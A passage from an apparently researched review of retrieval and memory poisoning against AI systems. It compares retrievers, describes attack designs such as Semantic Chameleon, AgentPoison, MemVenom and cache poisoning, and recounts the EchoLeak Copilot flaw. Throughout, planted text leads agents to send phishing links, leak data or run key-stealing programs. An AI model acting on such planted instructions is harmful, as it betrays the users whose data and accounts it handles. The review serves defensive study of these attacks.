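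A filter with a 95% threshold removed every full copy of the query on both collections. Ranking quality on the clean corpus fell only from 0.465 to 0.440 on SciFact, but it fell by half on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134. When a query has only two or three words, most good documents contain all of them, so the filter removes the documents the user wants.

The same threshold was much less effective against documents containing only four of the query's words, which still surfaced for 78.0% of SciFact queries and 22.3% of NFCorpus queries. Lowering the threshold to 40% cut these rates to 5.3% and 0.3%, but it also reduced ranking quality on the clean corpora to 0.082 and 0.065, making the search nearly useless. No threshold worked well on both collections.

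A filter that uses more than word overlap may do better. Zhou and colleagues' filter combines relevance with signs of search manipulation and instructions addressed to a model. It reduced exposure to 14–16% on all three of their retrievers. But they developed it using the same four kinds of planted page that they tested it on, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a new kind.

### Why one large comparison found BM25 more exposed

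In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) compared three retrievers: BM25, a dense BGE model, and a graph-based retriever that follows links between related documents. They ran all 432 combinations of two datasets, three retrievers, three values of k (2, 3 and 5), three arrangements of clean and poisoned databases, two answering models and four ways of splitting documents. They tested each combination on questions from a set of 100 matched pairs from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

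They then used a regression to estimate the effect of each setting with the others held equal. These are the estimates for the two other retrievers relative to BM25, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Dense BGE | Graph-based |
|---|---|---|
| Planted document in the top-k | −4.0 | −17.0 |
| Model gives the false answer | −7.3 | −14.3 |
| Model gives the correct answer | +9.8 | +6.5 |
| Model declines to answer | −2.5 | +7.8 |

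BM25 was the most exposed of the three retrievers, but the attack's design favoured this result. Pereira and colleagues began each planted text with a sentence containing the question and the false answer, and repeated key terms from the question later on. They included the question deliberately to create a strong overlap in wording. Texts written to match the dense model's vectors might have reversed the order. Even though the overlap helped the attack against BM25, the dense model reduced exposure by only four points.

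The dense retriever changed the answers more than it changed exposure to planted documents. It probably found better genuine passages, so the answering model had more correct evidence when a planted document got through. Some of the graph-based retriever's apparent safety came with more refusals to answer.

Pereira and colleagues also report a "score margin", the best planted document's score minus the best genuine document's score. The margin was 0.40 lower with the dense model than with BM25, and 0.32 lower with the graph-based retriever. They interpret this as further evidence that planted documents compete less well in those two retrievers. But they describe no rescaling of the scores, and a gap of 0.4 would be very large for cosine similarities and trivial for BM25 scores. The margins therefore can't be compared across retrievers, unlike the share of queries for which a planted document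 reaches the top-k.

The dataset mattered as much as the retriever. On HotpotQA, planted documents almost always reached the top-k at higher values of k with every retriever. The dense and graph-based retrievers gave most of their protection on MS-MARCO.

### Retrievers built on large language models

The models in the 2023 experiment are small by current standards. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, repeated the universal attack on eight dense retrievers, six of them built on large language models. They had full access to each model's weights and again used HotFlip to make passages of 50 tokens. These are the shares of unseen queries that returned at least one of 50 planted passages in the top 20:

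| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (older type) | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 (older type) | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the newer models were much harder to poison than Contriever, and GTE matched BM25's 0% attack success rate. Within the Qwen3-Embedding family, size helped protect against poisoning. On HotpotQA, the success rate was 25.1% for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 11.0% for the largest, with 8 billion.

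This seems to conflict with Ben-Tov and Sharif's finding that Qwen3-Embedding was about as vulnerable as the average older encoder. But they attacked single topics, and a model that keeps unrelated subjects far apart can still place questions about one subject close together. They also used GASLITE, a stronger search than HotFlip. The search matters a great deal. With ten passages on Natural Questions, Li and colleagues reached 78.8% of the queries on Contriever, compared with 98.1% in the 2023 study. GTE's 0% therefore applies to one search method and one very broad target, and doesn't show that GTE would resist a document aimed at a brand or topic.

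Li and colleagues could not explain GTE's resistance because its developers have not published its training details. They found that on MS-MARCO, models whose document vectors crowd together were easier to attack (a correlation of 0.91 across seven retrievers). A possible reason, based on the formula for the average vector, is that a higher c brings one document closer to all queries. But crowding affects genuine documents too, and seven models are too few to settle the matter. The researchers trained a small Qwen3 model to spread its vectors out, and it became no better at handling reworded queries. They don't report whether it became harder to poison.

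Passages made for one retriever surfaced for less than 1% of queries on any other, so the attacker needs to know which retriever the system uses.

These results weaken the case for choosing BM25 to protect against universal passages, because some dense retrievers offer most or all of the same protection, at least against HotFlip, and rank documents much better. Li and colleagues estimated average ranking quality over 11 types of search task at 30.4 out of 100 for BM25, 48.1 for GTE and 49.1 for Qwen3-Embedding.

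### When a planted document has to satisfy both

As the earlier rank-fusion example showed, a hybrid retriever can lower the rank of a document that does well in only one of its two rankings. A universal passage would therefore often drop out of the top results, although none of the studies discussed here tested this.

Most published tests of hybrid retrievers use documents tuned to a single query, and their results differ sharply. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) found that a hybrid cut the retrieval of documents tuned only for vector similarity from 38% to 0%, but retrieved documents tuned for both vector similarity and shared words every time.

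Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, found that combining BM25 with dense search did little to keep out planted documents. For each of 3,452 questions from Natural Questions, Qian took the genuine passage that ranked first, adjusted its wording to keep its vector close to the question, and added a sentence with a false answer. A limit on perplexity kept the text fluent. The planted document reached the top ten 84.6% of the time with Contriever and 79.2% of the time with the hybrid.

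The likely reason is that Qian's documents started from text that already answered the question. Such text shares many words with the question, so the documents did well under BM25 without being tuned for it. Thornton's attack changed words only to improve the vector, which did not require them to match the words in the query.

The starting text probably also explains why Qian's documents worked on retrievers they were not made for. They reached the top ten 72.8% of the time on DPR, 61.4% on a newer version of ColBERT, and 57–65% on two commercial models from OpenAI and Cohere. Universal passages almost never transfer this way, because they are strings of disconnected words that exploit the quirks of one encoder. A fluent passage about the right subject is relevant under almost any scoring rule, so a defender can't easily escape it by switching retrievers.

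Learned sparse retrievers, of which SPLADE is the best-known family, are another way of combining the two approaches. A neural network gives each text a list of weighted words from a fixed vocabulary. As in BM25, a document scores only for words on its list that the query shares, but the network can add words that the text doesn't contain, such as "vehicle" for a passage about cars. Some of the added words look unrelated to the text, and *Understanding Wacky Weights* (2026) found that these mainly help on the kind of data the model trained on.

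There appears to be no published test of corpus poisoning against SPLADE. SPLADE matches queries and documents through shared words, which might limit universal passages as it does under BM25. But a neural network assigns those words and their weights, so an attacker with access to the network could use gradients to look for text that is assigned many useful words at once. The network can also assign seemingly unrelated words, which is a particular concern because a planted document could match a query through a word that doesn't appear in its text.

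### Trigger words under BM25

BM25's formula gives some idea of how a trigger document would rank, without an experiment. Suppose a user asks about the battery of a certain brand's controller, and the corpus has a million documents. If "battery" and "controller" each occur in 1% of them, each word has an IDF of 4.6.

If 1,000 documents mention the brand, its name has an IDF of 6.9. A planted document that repeats only the name can't score above 6.9, so a genuine document of average length that contains each of the three words once outranks it with a score of 8.5. There are probably enough such documents to keep the planted one out of the results.

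If only four documents mention the brand, including the planted one, the name's IDF rises to 12.3. A planted document of average length that mentions the name ten times scores 11.3, while a document without the name can't exceed 9.2. The planted document therefore ranks in the top four, as it would for many other questions about the brand. It scores zero for any query that shares none of its words.

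Rare names could therefore be effective triggers under BM25, and an attacker would not need optimised text or access to a model. Obvious examples are the names of new products, little-known people and internal projects. In a large public corpus, well-known brands should be much harder to target this way. A defender can check which names are at risk by counting the documents that mention them.

The table below shows how often planted text surfaced in the tests discussed so far. The tests used different corpora, numbers of planted documents and values of k, so small differences between cells mean little.

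| Planted text | Lexical | Dense | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the query | 88–100% | 99–100%, but 0–18% when inserted once in unrelated text | 91–100% |
| Passage tuned to one query | Not tested | 38–100% | 0% or 100% in one study, depending on the tuning; 79% in another |
| Universal passages (50 planted) | 0%, with a weak search | 0–99.5%, depending on model and dataset | Not tested |
| Topic passages | Not tested | More than half of queries on six of nine models | Not tested |
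| Trigger passage | Not tested | 89–100% for the main triggers on Contriever, 38–71% on DPR | Not tested |

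## Do planted documents stay silent for other queries?

Few studies of poisoning measure how often planted documents surface for queries the attacker did not choose. For example, Chaudhari and colleagues report Phantom's failure rates only for queries that contain the trigger. *BadRAG* (2024) states that retrieval "works well for clean queries", which could be true even if a planted document sometimes ranked fifth. In tests of *MemVenom* (2026), an attack on the memories of web agents, poisoned memories rarely surfaced without the trigger.

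In studies that tested other queries, planted documents almost never surfaced for unrelated questions, but they often surfaced for questions on the same subject as the target query.

### Unrelated questions

In the PoisonedRAG experiment, planted texts were retrieved for three of 1,000 questions that they did not target. Zhao and colleagues put 100 planted documents into the Natural Questions corpus at once, asked 100 unrelated questions, and found none of the documents in any top five results. The model worded 15 of its 100 replies differently than before the planting, although the retrieved texts had changed for only one question. Comparing answers before and after planting is therefore a poor way to check whether planted documents were retrieved.

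Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval*, ran a similar check on ProDVa, a system that designs proteins from written requests. ProDVa first searches a corpus of 712,248 records for the 16 whose descriptions best match the request. For each of 100 requests, they added a record describing an unrelated function, and it never reached the top 16.

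A single planted document that doesn't surface for any of 100 test queries could still surface for about 3% of queries overall. Showing that it surfaces as rarely as most ordinary documents in Pathak and Sharma's test (at most 0.07% of queries) would take about 4,300 queries in which it never surfaces. The result from Zhao and colleagues is stronger than it looks because it covers 100 planted documents together. If at most 3% of unrelated questions surface any of them, the average one surfaces for roughly 0.03% or less.

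But all of these tests used mostly unrelated queries, which almost any document would pass.

### A sleeper and a trigger document

Thornton, an independent researcher, published a more demanding test in *Semantic Chameleon* (March 2026). Each attack plants two documents, a "sleeper" and a "trigger" (here a document, not a word in the query). The sleeper is mostly ordinary text on the subject, with phrases meant to place its vector near the trigger's. The trigger opens with ordinary text and then gives harmful instructions. Thornton uses two documents because a single one would have to score high for the target query and low for benign ones, and these aims conflict.

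A search similar to HotFlip then replaces up to 15% of each document's tokens to minimise a loss. With the published weights filled in, the sleeper's loss is

0.4 × [1 − cos(sleeper, benign query)] + 0.3 × cos(sleeper, target query) + 0.3 × cos(sleeper, trigger document)

where cos is cosine similarity. Minimising it makes the sleeper more similar to a benign query, and less similar to both the target query and the trigger document. That is the reverse of what a dormant document needs, and it contradicts Thornton's own description of the sleeper. The loss for the trigger document rewards similarity to the target query and to the sleeper, and has no term for benign queries. The printed formula may just have the wrong signs. If the experiments used it as printed, though, the search was working against silence, and a better attacker might do better than the results suggest.

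An attack succeeds if it is both retrieved, meaning both documents reach the top results for the target query, and stealthy, meaning the benign retrieval rate is under 30%. The 30% limit is very loose. Even the natural hubs that Pathak and Sharma identified surfaced for a median of 0.11% of queries. Thornton calls the limit deliberately generous and suggests that real systems would use one below 5%.

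Thornton also tried only five benign queries per target, so a pair could apparently surface for one of them and still pass. A pair that surfaces for 30% of such queries overall has about an even chance of passing. Documents that never surface for any query also pass, although they are useless to the attacker.

### Retrieved or silent, but seldom both

The study used 67,941 questions and answers from Security Stack Exchange, a forum about computer security, and 96,561 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In a pilot on each corpus, Thornton ran three attacks on each of three target queries and retrieved ten documents. These are the results on the forum:

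| Subject of the target query | Both documents surfaced | Stealthy | Both conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing a company's login checks | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Extracting data from databases | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Overriding a model's instructions | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

One attack in nine succeeded, and each of the other eight failed exactly one of the two conditions.

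Thornton then ran 50 attacks on the forum, this time retrieving only five documents. At least one planted document surfaced for the target query in 36 attacks (72%) and both did in 19 (38%), but only three attacks (6%) were also stealthy. With so few successes, the true overall success rate could be from 2% to 16%. A variant labelled "stealth-optimized" got both documents retrieved 41% of the time, about as often as the other two variants.

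The paper gives two totals for stealthy attacks in this test, 31 (62%) in one table and 24 (48%) in another, and doesn't explain the difference. By either count, most of the stealthy attacks failed to get both documents retrieved. Three of the 19 pairs that were retrieved together were stealthy, compared with 28 of the other 31 by the higher count, or 21 by the lower.

In the pilot on Wikipedia, all nine document pairs surfaced for their targets, but none was stealthy, with benign retrieval rates of 50–70%. Thornton repeated the test with 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 articles. Both documents surfaced in every attack, but again none was stealthy, and the average benign retrieval rate was 92–100%.

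### What hybrid retrieval changed

Thornton's main recommendation is to add BM25 to vector search. The study combined the two with a weighted sum of their rescaled scores, setting α, the weight on the vector score, to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Corpus and search | Attacks | Both documents surfaced | Stealthy | Both conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, vector only | 50 | 38% | 62% or 48% | 6% |
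| Forum, hybrid | 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 forum posts, hybrid, documents tuned for both scores | 25 | 100% | 20–44% | 20–44% |
| 2,000 Wikipedia articles, vector only | 25 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 Wikipedia articles, hybrid | 25 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Retrieval on the forum fell from 38% to 0% at all three weights, a drop too large to be chance. But overall success fell from three attacks in 50 to none, which could easily be chance.

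On the Wikipedia sample, hybrid retrieval returned both documents every time, at every weight. This limits the paper's main claim, because adding BM25 evidently doesn't always keep out documents tuned for vector similarity. It can do so only if enough genuine documents match the query in both wording and meaning. Such documents were probably common on the forum and rare among the 2,000 Wikipedia articles.

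When Thornton tuned the documents for shared words as well as vector similarity, they got past hybrid retrieval on the forum sample too, with overall success of 20–44%. The paper compares this with 38% for vector search and presents it as evidence that hybrid retrieval still makes attacks significantly harder. But the 38% counts retrieval alone. Overall success against vector search was 6%, so the better-tuned attack did better against hybrid retrieval than the simpler one did against vector search. The better-tuned attack also competed with only 2,000 posts instead of 67,941, which made retrieval easier, so the comparison doesn't show that hybrid retrieval is worse either.

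Thornton advises giving BM25 at least half the weight, but the results don't support this. The simpler attack on the forum failed at all three weights. The better-tuned attack succeeded 11 times in 25 when BM25 had the most weight and five times when it had the least, although that difference could be chance.

Adding only keywords to the planted documents was never enough for the hybrid to retrieve both of them in the 25 set-ups. This is a little surprising, since copies of the query surfaced at least 91% of the time in the hybrid that Sung and colleagues tested. The difference may be because Thornton's documents were much longer than a query and two of them had to fit into the top five.

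In a smaller test, Thornton used 156,777 documents from a network security vendor. Planted documents made for other corpora did not surface in any of three scenarios, while documents made with the vendor system's encoder ranked first or second in all three. Thornton concludes that attacks depend on the corpus, but the encoder also changed, which could explain the result because optimised documents seldom work on an encoder they were not made for.

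### Five models and a detector

Thornton also tested the two planted documents without retrieval, by placing them in each model's context alongside five genuine documents. Five models each got 15 scenarios. The attack succeeded in 47% of scenarios with GPT-5.3, 53% with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 93% with Llama 4. The first four models' results differ by at most two scenarios, which is too few to rank them.

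These successes were determined by an automatic comparison with the planted text. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, found a safety violation in only 7% of Claude's replies, compared with 33% for GPT-5.3 and 87–93% for the other three models. Thornton attributes Claude's low rate to its often acknowledging the planted text without giving usable instructions. If that is right, the 60% figure overstates the harm.

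No model produced harmful output when the sleeper was alone in the context, which shows that the trigger document is necessary. Thornton takes this as support for the two-document design, but the test had no condition with the trigger document alone, so there is no evidence that the sleeper contributes anything.

The study's detector, called query pattern differential, uses dormancy itself as a warning sign. It gives each document the score

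retrievals for sensitive queries / (retrievals for sensitive queries + retrievals for benign queries)

A score near 1 means that the document surfaces almost only for sensitive queries. Thornton compared a detector based on this score with three others, which looked for unusual words, unusual vectors, and documents that surface together unusually often. He rated them by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of planted documents found and is 1 for a perfect detector. The new detector scored 0.63 on Wikipedia and 0.17 on the forum, while the best of the others scored 0.40 and 0.01. When the threshold was set to flag 0.01% of genuine documents, which Thornton estimated would produce about seven to ten alerts a day, the new detector found 67% of the planted documents on Wikipedia and 17% on the forum.

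So a detector designed to notice selective documents worked better on the corpus where the planted documents were not selective. This is probably because few genuine Wikipedia articles surface for security questions, so the planted ones stood out. On a security forum, a genuine post about recovering a lost password may also surface only for sensitive queries. The defender has to decide in advance which queries are sensitive, and the detector can't score a document until a query retrieves it.

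### Questions on the same topic

Thornton's benign queries seem to have been close in subject to the targets, since Thornton attributes the unwanted retrievals to security-related words in those queries. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, ran a much larger test. They chose 10 or 15 questions on a topic such as diabetes treatment or home pest control, and planted four PoisonedRAG-style documents for each question, all promoting the same claim. They then ran 5,000 other questions on the same topic against Wikipedia and retrieved five documents for each.

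With 10,000 documents in the corpus, 90.8% of the new questions returned at least one planted document. With 100,000, only 9.6% did. At both sizes, the planted documents surfaced for all of the original questions they were meant to target.

Chen and colleagues treat the 90.8% as a measure of the attack's reach, but for an attacker interested only in the original 10 or 15 questions, it is an off-target rate. The researchers' questions asked for advice, which Wikipedia seldom gives, so the planted documents may have faced unusually weak competition. These documents also shared a claim about the topic, which may have made them broader than ordinary PoisonedRAG texts. Even so, the rate is far higher than the 0.3% for PoisonedRAG's mostly unrelated questions.

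In this test, planted documents could also stay silent because the search missed them. Many large systems use an index called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each document to others with similar vectors. The search follows these links towards the query instead of scoring the whole corpus, so it can miss a planted document that would have ranked in the top five. Compared with an exact search, HNSW lowered the on-target retrieval rate of Topic-FlipRAG, the earlier topic attack, by 8.6 percentage points with 500,000 documents and by 17.4 with a million. These misses don't help an attacker, because they affect target queries too. Chen and colleagues designed a group of 60 documents that this kind of search finds more easily. In a corpus of two million documents, at least one of the 60 surfaced for 74% of new questions on the topic.

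### Rewordings of the target

The closest query to a target is a rewording of it. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve examples for writing code, tested 85 programming requests, each with its own planted item. After the researchers reworded the requests, every planted item still ranked in the top three. Average similarity fell only from 0.772 to 0.724, and successful attacks fell from 79 to 78.

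Koilakos and colleagues reworded the planted record instead of the request. A record that closely repeated the request reached the top 16 for 58% of requests, while one that described the same function in other words did so for 21%, on a subset of the requests. ProDVa's requests and the descriptions in its corpus follow the same rigid template, so many genuine records matched closely, and even the sixteenth-best had a similarity of 0.93. A reworded record no longer fitted the template and usually scored lower than that. Whether a planted document surfaces for a paraphrase therefore depends on how closely genuine documents match the request, as well as on how much similarity the rewording loses.

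*Confundo* (2026), which proposes an attack meant to withstand changes in practical systems, found that earlier attacks became less effective when users paraphrased their questions. It measured effectiveness by attack success rate, which doesn't show whether the planted documents stopped surfacing or still surfaced but no longer influenced the models' answers.

### What makes silence hard

Planted documents can face weaker competition from genuine ones when queries are worded differently. Koilakos and colleagues also rewrote each templated request in ordinary language. The similarity of the sixteenth-best genuine record to the request fell from 0.93 to 0.83, and the planted record matched to the request surfaced 97% of the time instead of 58%. In a separate test, they inserted 1,500 broadly worded records not written for any particular request. At least one of these surfaced for 14% of templated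 requests and 60% of those in ordinary language. An attacker who tests a document only on templated queries could therefore greatly underestimate how often real users will retrieve it.

Removing genuine records had a similar effect. Planted records surfaced more often as Koilakos and colleagues searched smaller samples of the corpus. A document that stays silent in a company-wide index can therefore surface often in one that covers a single department.

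Thornton attributes the Wikipedia results to vocabulary. Security terms are unusual in a general encyclopedia, so a document full of them surfaces for any benign query that contains one. On the forum, many genuine posts use the same terms. The Wikipedia results resemble the earlier case of a rare brand name under BM25. Dense retrievers don't count rare words, but the outcome is similar if the corpus has fewer than five documents on the subject.

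Corpus size probably also mattered. The benign rate on Wikipedia was 50–70% with 96,561 articles and 92–100% with 2,000, even though the larger test retrieved ten documents per query and the smaller one was run with both five and ten. Thornton chose the smaller sample to preserve the vocabulary of the full corpus, but it contained fewer competing articles. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of scenarios.

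A planted document surfaces for other queries when too few genuine documents outrank it, which is more likely with neighbouring topics, small corpora and unusual vocabulary. The attacker can't simply choose a subject that the corpus covers well, because the same genuine documents also compete for the target query. In a corpus of millions, a document tied to one specific question can still be effective while seldom surfacing for other queries, as PoisonedRAG's texts were. Avoiding retrieval for other queries is much harder when the target is a whole subject, or when the corpus contains little about that subject apart from what the attacker has added.

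## Does it reach agents' memories and products in use?

Many AI agents keep a memory of notes on what they did in past tasks and what the user prefers. Before a new task, they look up the notes that match it best, usually by vector similarity, so the memory is a retrieval corpus. The agent writes much of this memory, but in doing so it draws on web pages, files and messages, which outsiders can influence.

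*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a document on network administration that says re-entering one's credentials on a certain website is standard procedure for staying on the Wi-Fi. An agent reads this and stores it as network policy. When somebody asks a related question in a later session, the agent finds the note and may send them to the attacker's site. The document gives the agent no instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss it. Like PoisonedRAG's texts, the memory is dormant because its subject is narrow, and ordinary questions on that subject can surface it without any special phrase.

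In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), instructions hidden in harmless-looking outside sources entered the memory of the agent OpenClaw in 73.7% of tests and of Anthropic's Claude Code in 66.9%. The attacks that followed succeeded 55.5% of the time against OpenClaw and 81.7% against Claude Code, apparently counting only cases in which the agent had stored the instruction.

A claim is probably easier to get into a memory than an exact wording. *MemPoison* (2026) notes that current memory systems select what to keep and rewrite it, while earlier attacks treated memory as a passive store. Rewriting should do little to a plain false claim, because its effect depends on its meaning, but it could ruin a string of tokens tuned for retrieval. The attack in *MemPoison* optimises its text to survive this step.

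### A trigger made for the retriever

AgentPoison, the most successful trigger-based attack in RAG Security Bench, doesn't wait for a word that people already use. The attacker designs the trigger together with the stored records. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, attacked agents whose memories pair past requests with their solutions. Each planted record is an ordinary request with the trigger inserted, followed by a harmful solution. The attacker looks for the trigger that minimises

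loss = − (average distance from requests with the trigger to the centres of the ordinary records) + λ × (average distance from requests with the trigger to their own average)

The first term moves requests with the trigger into an empty part of the vector space, and the second packs them close together, with the weight λ balancing the two. The planted records also contain the trigger, so they lie in the same place and are the nearest neighbours of any request that includes it. Requests without the trigger stay among the ordinary records. The search also requires the trigger to read naturally and to make the harmful action likely.

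Unlike the attacker in Phantom, the attacker in AgentPoison can choose a phrase that greatly shifts a query's vector. This largely removes the conflict between making planted documents surface for the chosen queries and keeping them hidden for all others. But the attacker then has to type the phrase into a request or, without direct access to the agent, get a user to include it.

Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent with 23,000 stored experiences, a question-answering agent with 10,000 Wikipedia passages and a patient-records agent with 700 experiences. They planted 20 records in the first, 4 in the second and 2 in the third. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or versions of Llama 3, and the attacker had the encoder's weights. For 81.2% of requests with the trigger, the agent retrieved only planted records. Retrieval rates were still 66–88% when GPT-3.5 reworded the trigger, so the exact phrase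 isn't essential.

The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, but the attack had its intended final effect in only 62.6% of tests, and even that figure may be too high. With Llama 3, the patient-records agent generated the harmful action in only 8% or 22% of the cases where it had retrieved planted records, depending on the retriever. Yet the study counts a final effect in 66–69% of all cases, so some of those effects probably had other causes.

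On requests without the trigger, the agents' accuracy fell by an average of 0.74 percentage points. This suggests the planted records seldom did harm on ordinary requests, but it doesn't show how often the agents retrieved them.

### A trigger on the screen

The web agents in *MemVenom* search their memory using a screenshot of the current page. The trigger is a visual pattern at a fixed position on the page, so no user has to type anything. The attacker optimises the pattern much as in AgentPoison, so that screenshots containing it lie close together and far from both ordinary screenshots and existing memories. The paper assumes that the attacker can only add memories, which leaves open how the pattern gets onto pages the agent visits. An attacker could show it on their own website.

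The experiments covered three agent programs, four models (including GPT-5.4) and four harmful goals, such as making a transfer at a fake bank. When the trigger was on the page, the agents retrieved poisoned memories more than 90% of the time in 47 of the 48 combinations and 54% of the time in the other. The share of runs in which the agent also carried out the attacker's goal ranged from 23% to 99%.

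The paper compares MemVenom with three earlier attacks, which it adapted to screenshots. These include the universal attack by Zhong, Huang and colleagues, and BadChain, which uses a trigger not tuned for retrieval. The ranges cover two models and two agent programs.

| Attack | Poisoned memory retrieved | Attacker's goal carried out |
|---|---|---|
| MemVenom | 95–99% | 80–94% |
| AgentPoison | 90–98% | 68–87% |
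| Universal attack | 47–69% | 19–62% |
| BadChain | 17–41% | 8–33% |

The universal attack was less effective than MemVenom and less dormant. Its memories also surfaced for pages without the trigger, while MemVenom's rarely did. The paper shows this in a graph but gives no rates, so it's unclear how often MemVenom's memories surfaced without the trigger. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast. In their tests with GPT-3.5 and one type of retriever, the universal attack lowered accuracy on requests without a trigger by 5 to 11 percentage points, while AgentPoison lowered it by at most one.

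MemVenom's evidence that normal work is unaffected is weaker. The percentages it reports all correspond to a test of 17 tasks, of which the agents completed two to eight before the poisoning and one to nine afterwards. A test this small could easily miss a moderate loss of performance.

### Shared answer caches

Some services save money by reusing answers from a semantic cache, which stores each question's vector with the model's answer. If a new question's vector is similar enough to a stored one, the user gets the old answer and no model runs. Where users share a cache, an attacker can ask a question that combines a rewording of the victim's likely question with extra text that produces a bad answer. The service itself then stores that answer in the cache.

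The poisoned entry stays dormant for any question whose similarity to it is below the threshold. When it does surface, no genuine documents compete with it and no model can reject it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, got victims' questions to match the attacker's entry 86% of the time. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* confirmed that such attacks are practical on three major public clouds. A stricter threshold would make these attacks harder, but it would also reduce the savings that justify having a cache.

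Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, use the extra text to detect poisoned entries. Their defence deletes parts of the stored question and checks whether the remainder is closer to the new question than the whole was. If it is, and the deleted part also seems to have shaped the stored answer, the cache discards the match. This blocked 82–98% of poisoned entries at a false-positive rate of 5%.

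Some experimental systems store a model's internal state from earlier reasoning, which people can't read like a document. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026) poisoned such a store through the ordinary chat interface, and the attack succeeded on 16–46% of related questions.

### Does planted text surface under realistic conditions?

An attack on a real product fails if nobody's question retrieves the planted text. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies avoid this problem. In some, the user asks about the "latest email", which is the malicious one. In others, the corpus contains only the malicious text, or the user's query must contain an optimised trigger, as in AgentPoison.

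Researchers took 11 public collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and drew 100 queries from each. For each query, they planted one text, a command to answer "Yes" to any question, and checked whether a dense retriever ranked it in the top five. Without further optimisation, the text never reached the top five in any collection.

This is only partly reassuring, because the command was unrelated to the subject of any query. PoisonedRAG's false passages were about the subject, and they often surfaced even when they did not include a copy of the question. It is therefore hard to get an off-topic command retrieved, but much easier to get a false statement about the question's subject retrieved.

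Chang and colleagues then put a short string of tokens in front of the command. Their search samples many candidate strings, keeps those that bring the text closest to the query, and samples again from similar ones. It only needs to submit text to the encoder and get vectors back, without access to the encoder's weights. At commercial prices, the search cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per query. On seven collections, five to ten tokens were enough for the text to surface almost every time. MS-MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, required about 15 tokens for typical rates above 80%.

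The attack failed more often when genuine documents closely matched the query. On MS-MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the query of about 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. The size of the collection made no visible difference. Knowing the encoder still helped, since strings made for a small Qwen3 model surfaced only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. But strings made for OpenAI's model surfaced 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

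The most realistic test used an Enron employee's mailbox. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ten questions that the employee might often ask, and the researchers planted one malicious email per question. In the GPT-4o results, each cell gives the share of questions for which the malicious email reached the top five, then the attack success rate.

| Attacker's goal | Email begins with the question | Email begins with the optimised string and the question |
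|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 100%, 14% | 100%, 16% |
| Send out an email with a phishing link | 56%, 38% | 100%, 84% |
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | 100%, 99% | 98%, 98% |
| Run a program that steals access keys | 100%, 2% | 100%, 2% |
| The same, with a team of agents | 100%, 56% | 100%, 80% |

In Chang and colleagues' mailbox test, copying the question got the email into the top five every time for four of the five goals, although they describe the method as barely effective. This simple method may often be enough to get an email retrieved from a mailbox. The model's behavior after retrieval mattered more. A single GPT-4o agent almost never ran the program, but a team of agents often did. The researchers suggest that the agent running the program never saw the email and trusted the request because it came from another agent on the team.

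The test also favored the attacker because the researchers knew each question's wording when they wrote the email. This may not matter much, since the agents often reworded the question before searching, and in a separate test, paraphrasing the queries lowered retrieval by less than ten percentage points on most collections. Two other gaps are more important. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test hybrid search or rerankers, either of which might have kept the texts out of the results. They also measured only whether each text surfaced for its own question, so although the study shows that the texts can surface when intended, it doesn't show that they stay dormant otherwise.

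### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers have shown several times that text they planted can surface in real software. Examples include the tests on ChatRTX, OpenWebUI and a security vendor's documentation, and Noma Security's use of a shared Google Doc against Gemini.

EchoLeak is the best-documented flaw of this kind in a major product. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed that an attacker could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files, by sending someone an email, even if the recipient clicked on nothing. If a later question led Copilot to retrieve the email, hidden instructions in it would make Copilot send confidential data to the attacker. According to Aim Security's question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, any data available to the model then could leak, including the whole chat history. The flaw had a severity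 score of 9.3 out of 10.

*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, calls the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. "Real-world" refers to the product and does not imply that there were victims. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before it was disclosed. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft stated that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, and Aim Security's page adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, warns that the same technique may work on other RAG chatbots and agents.

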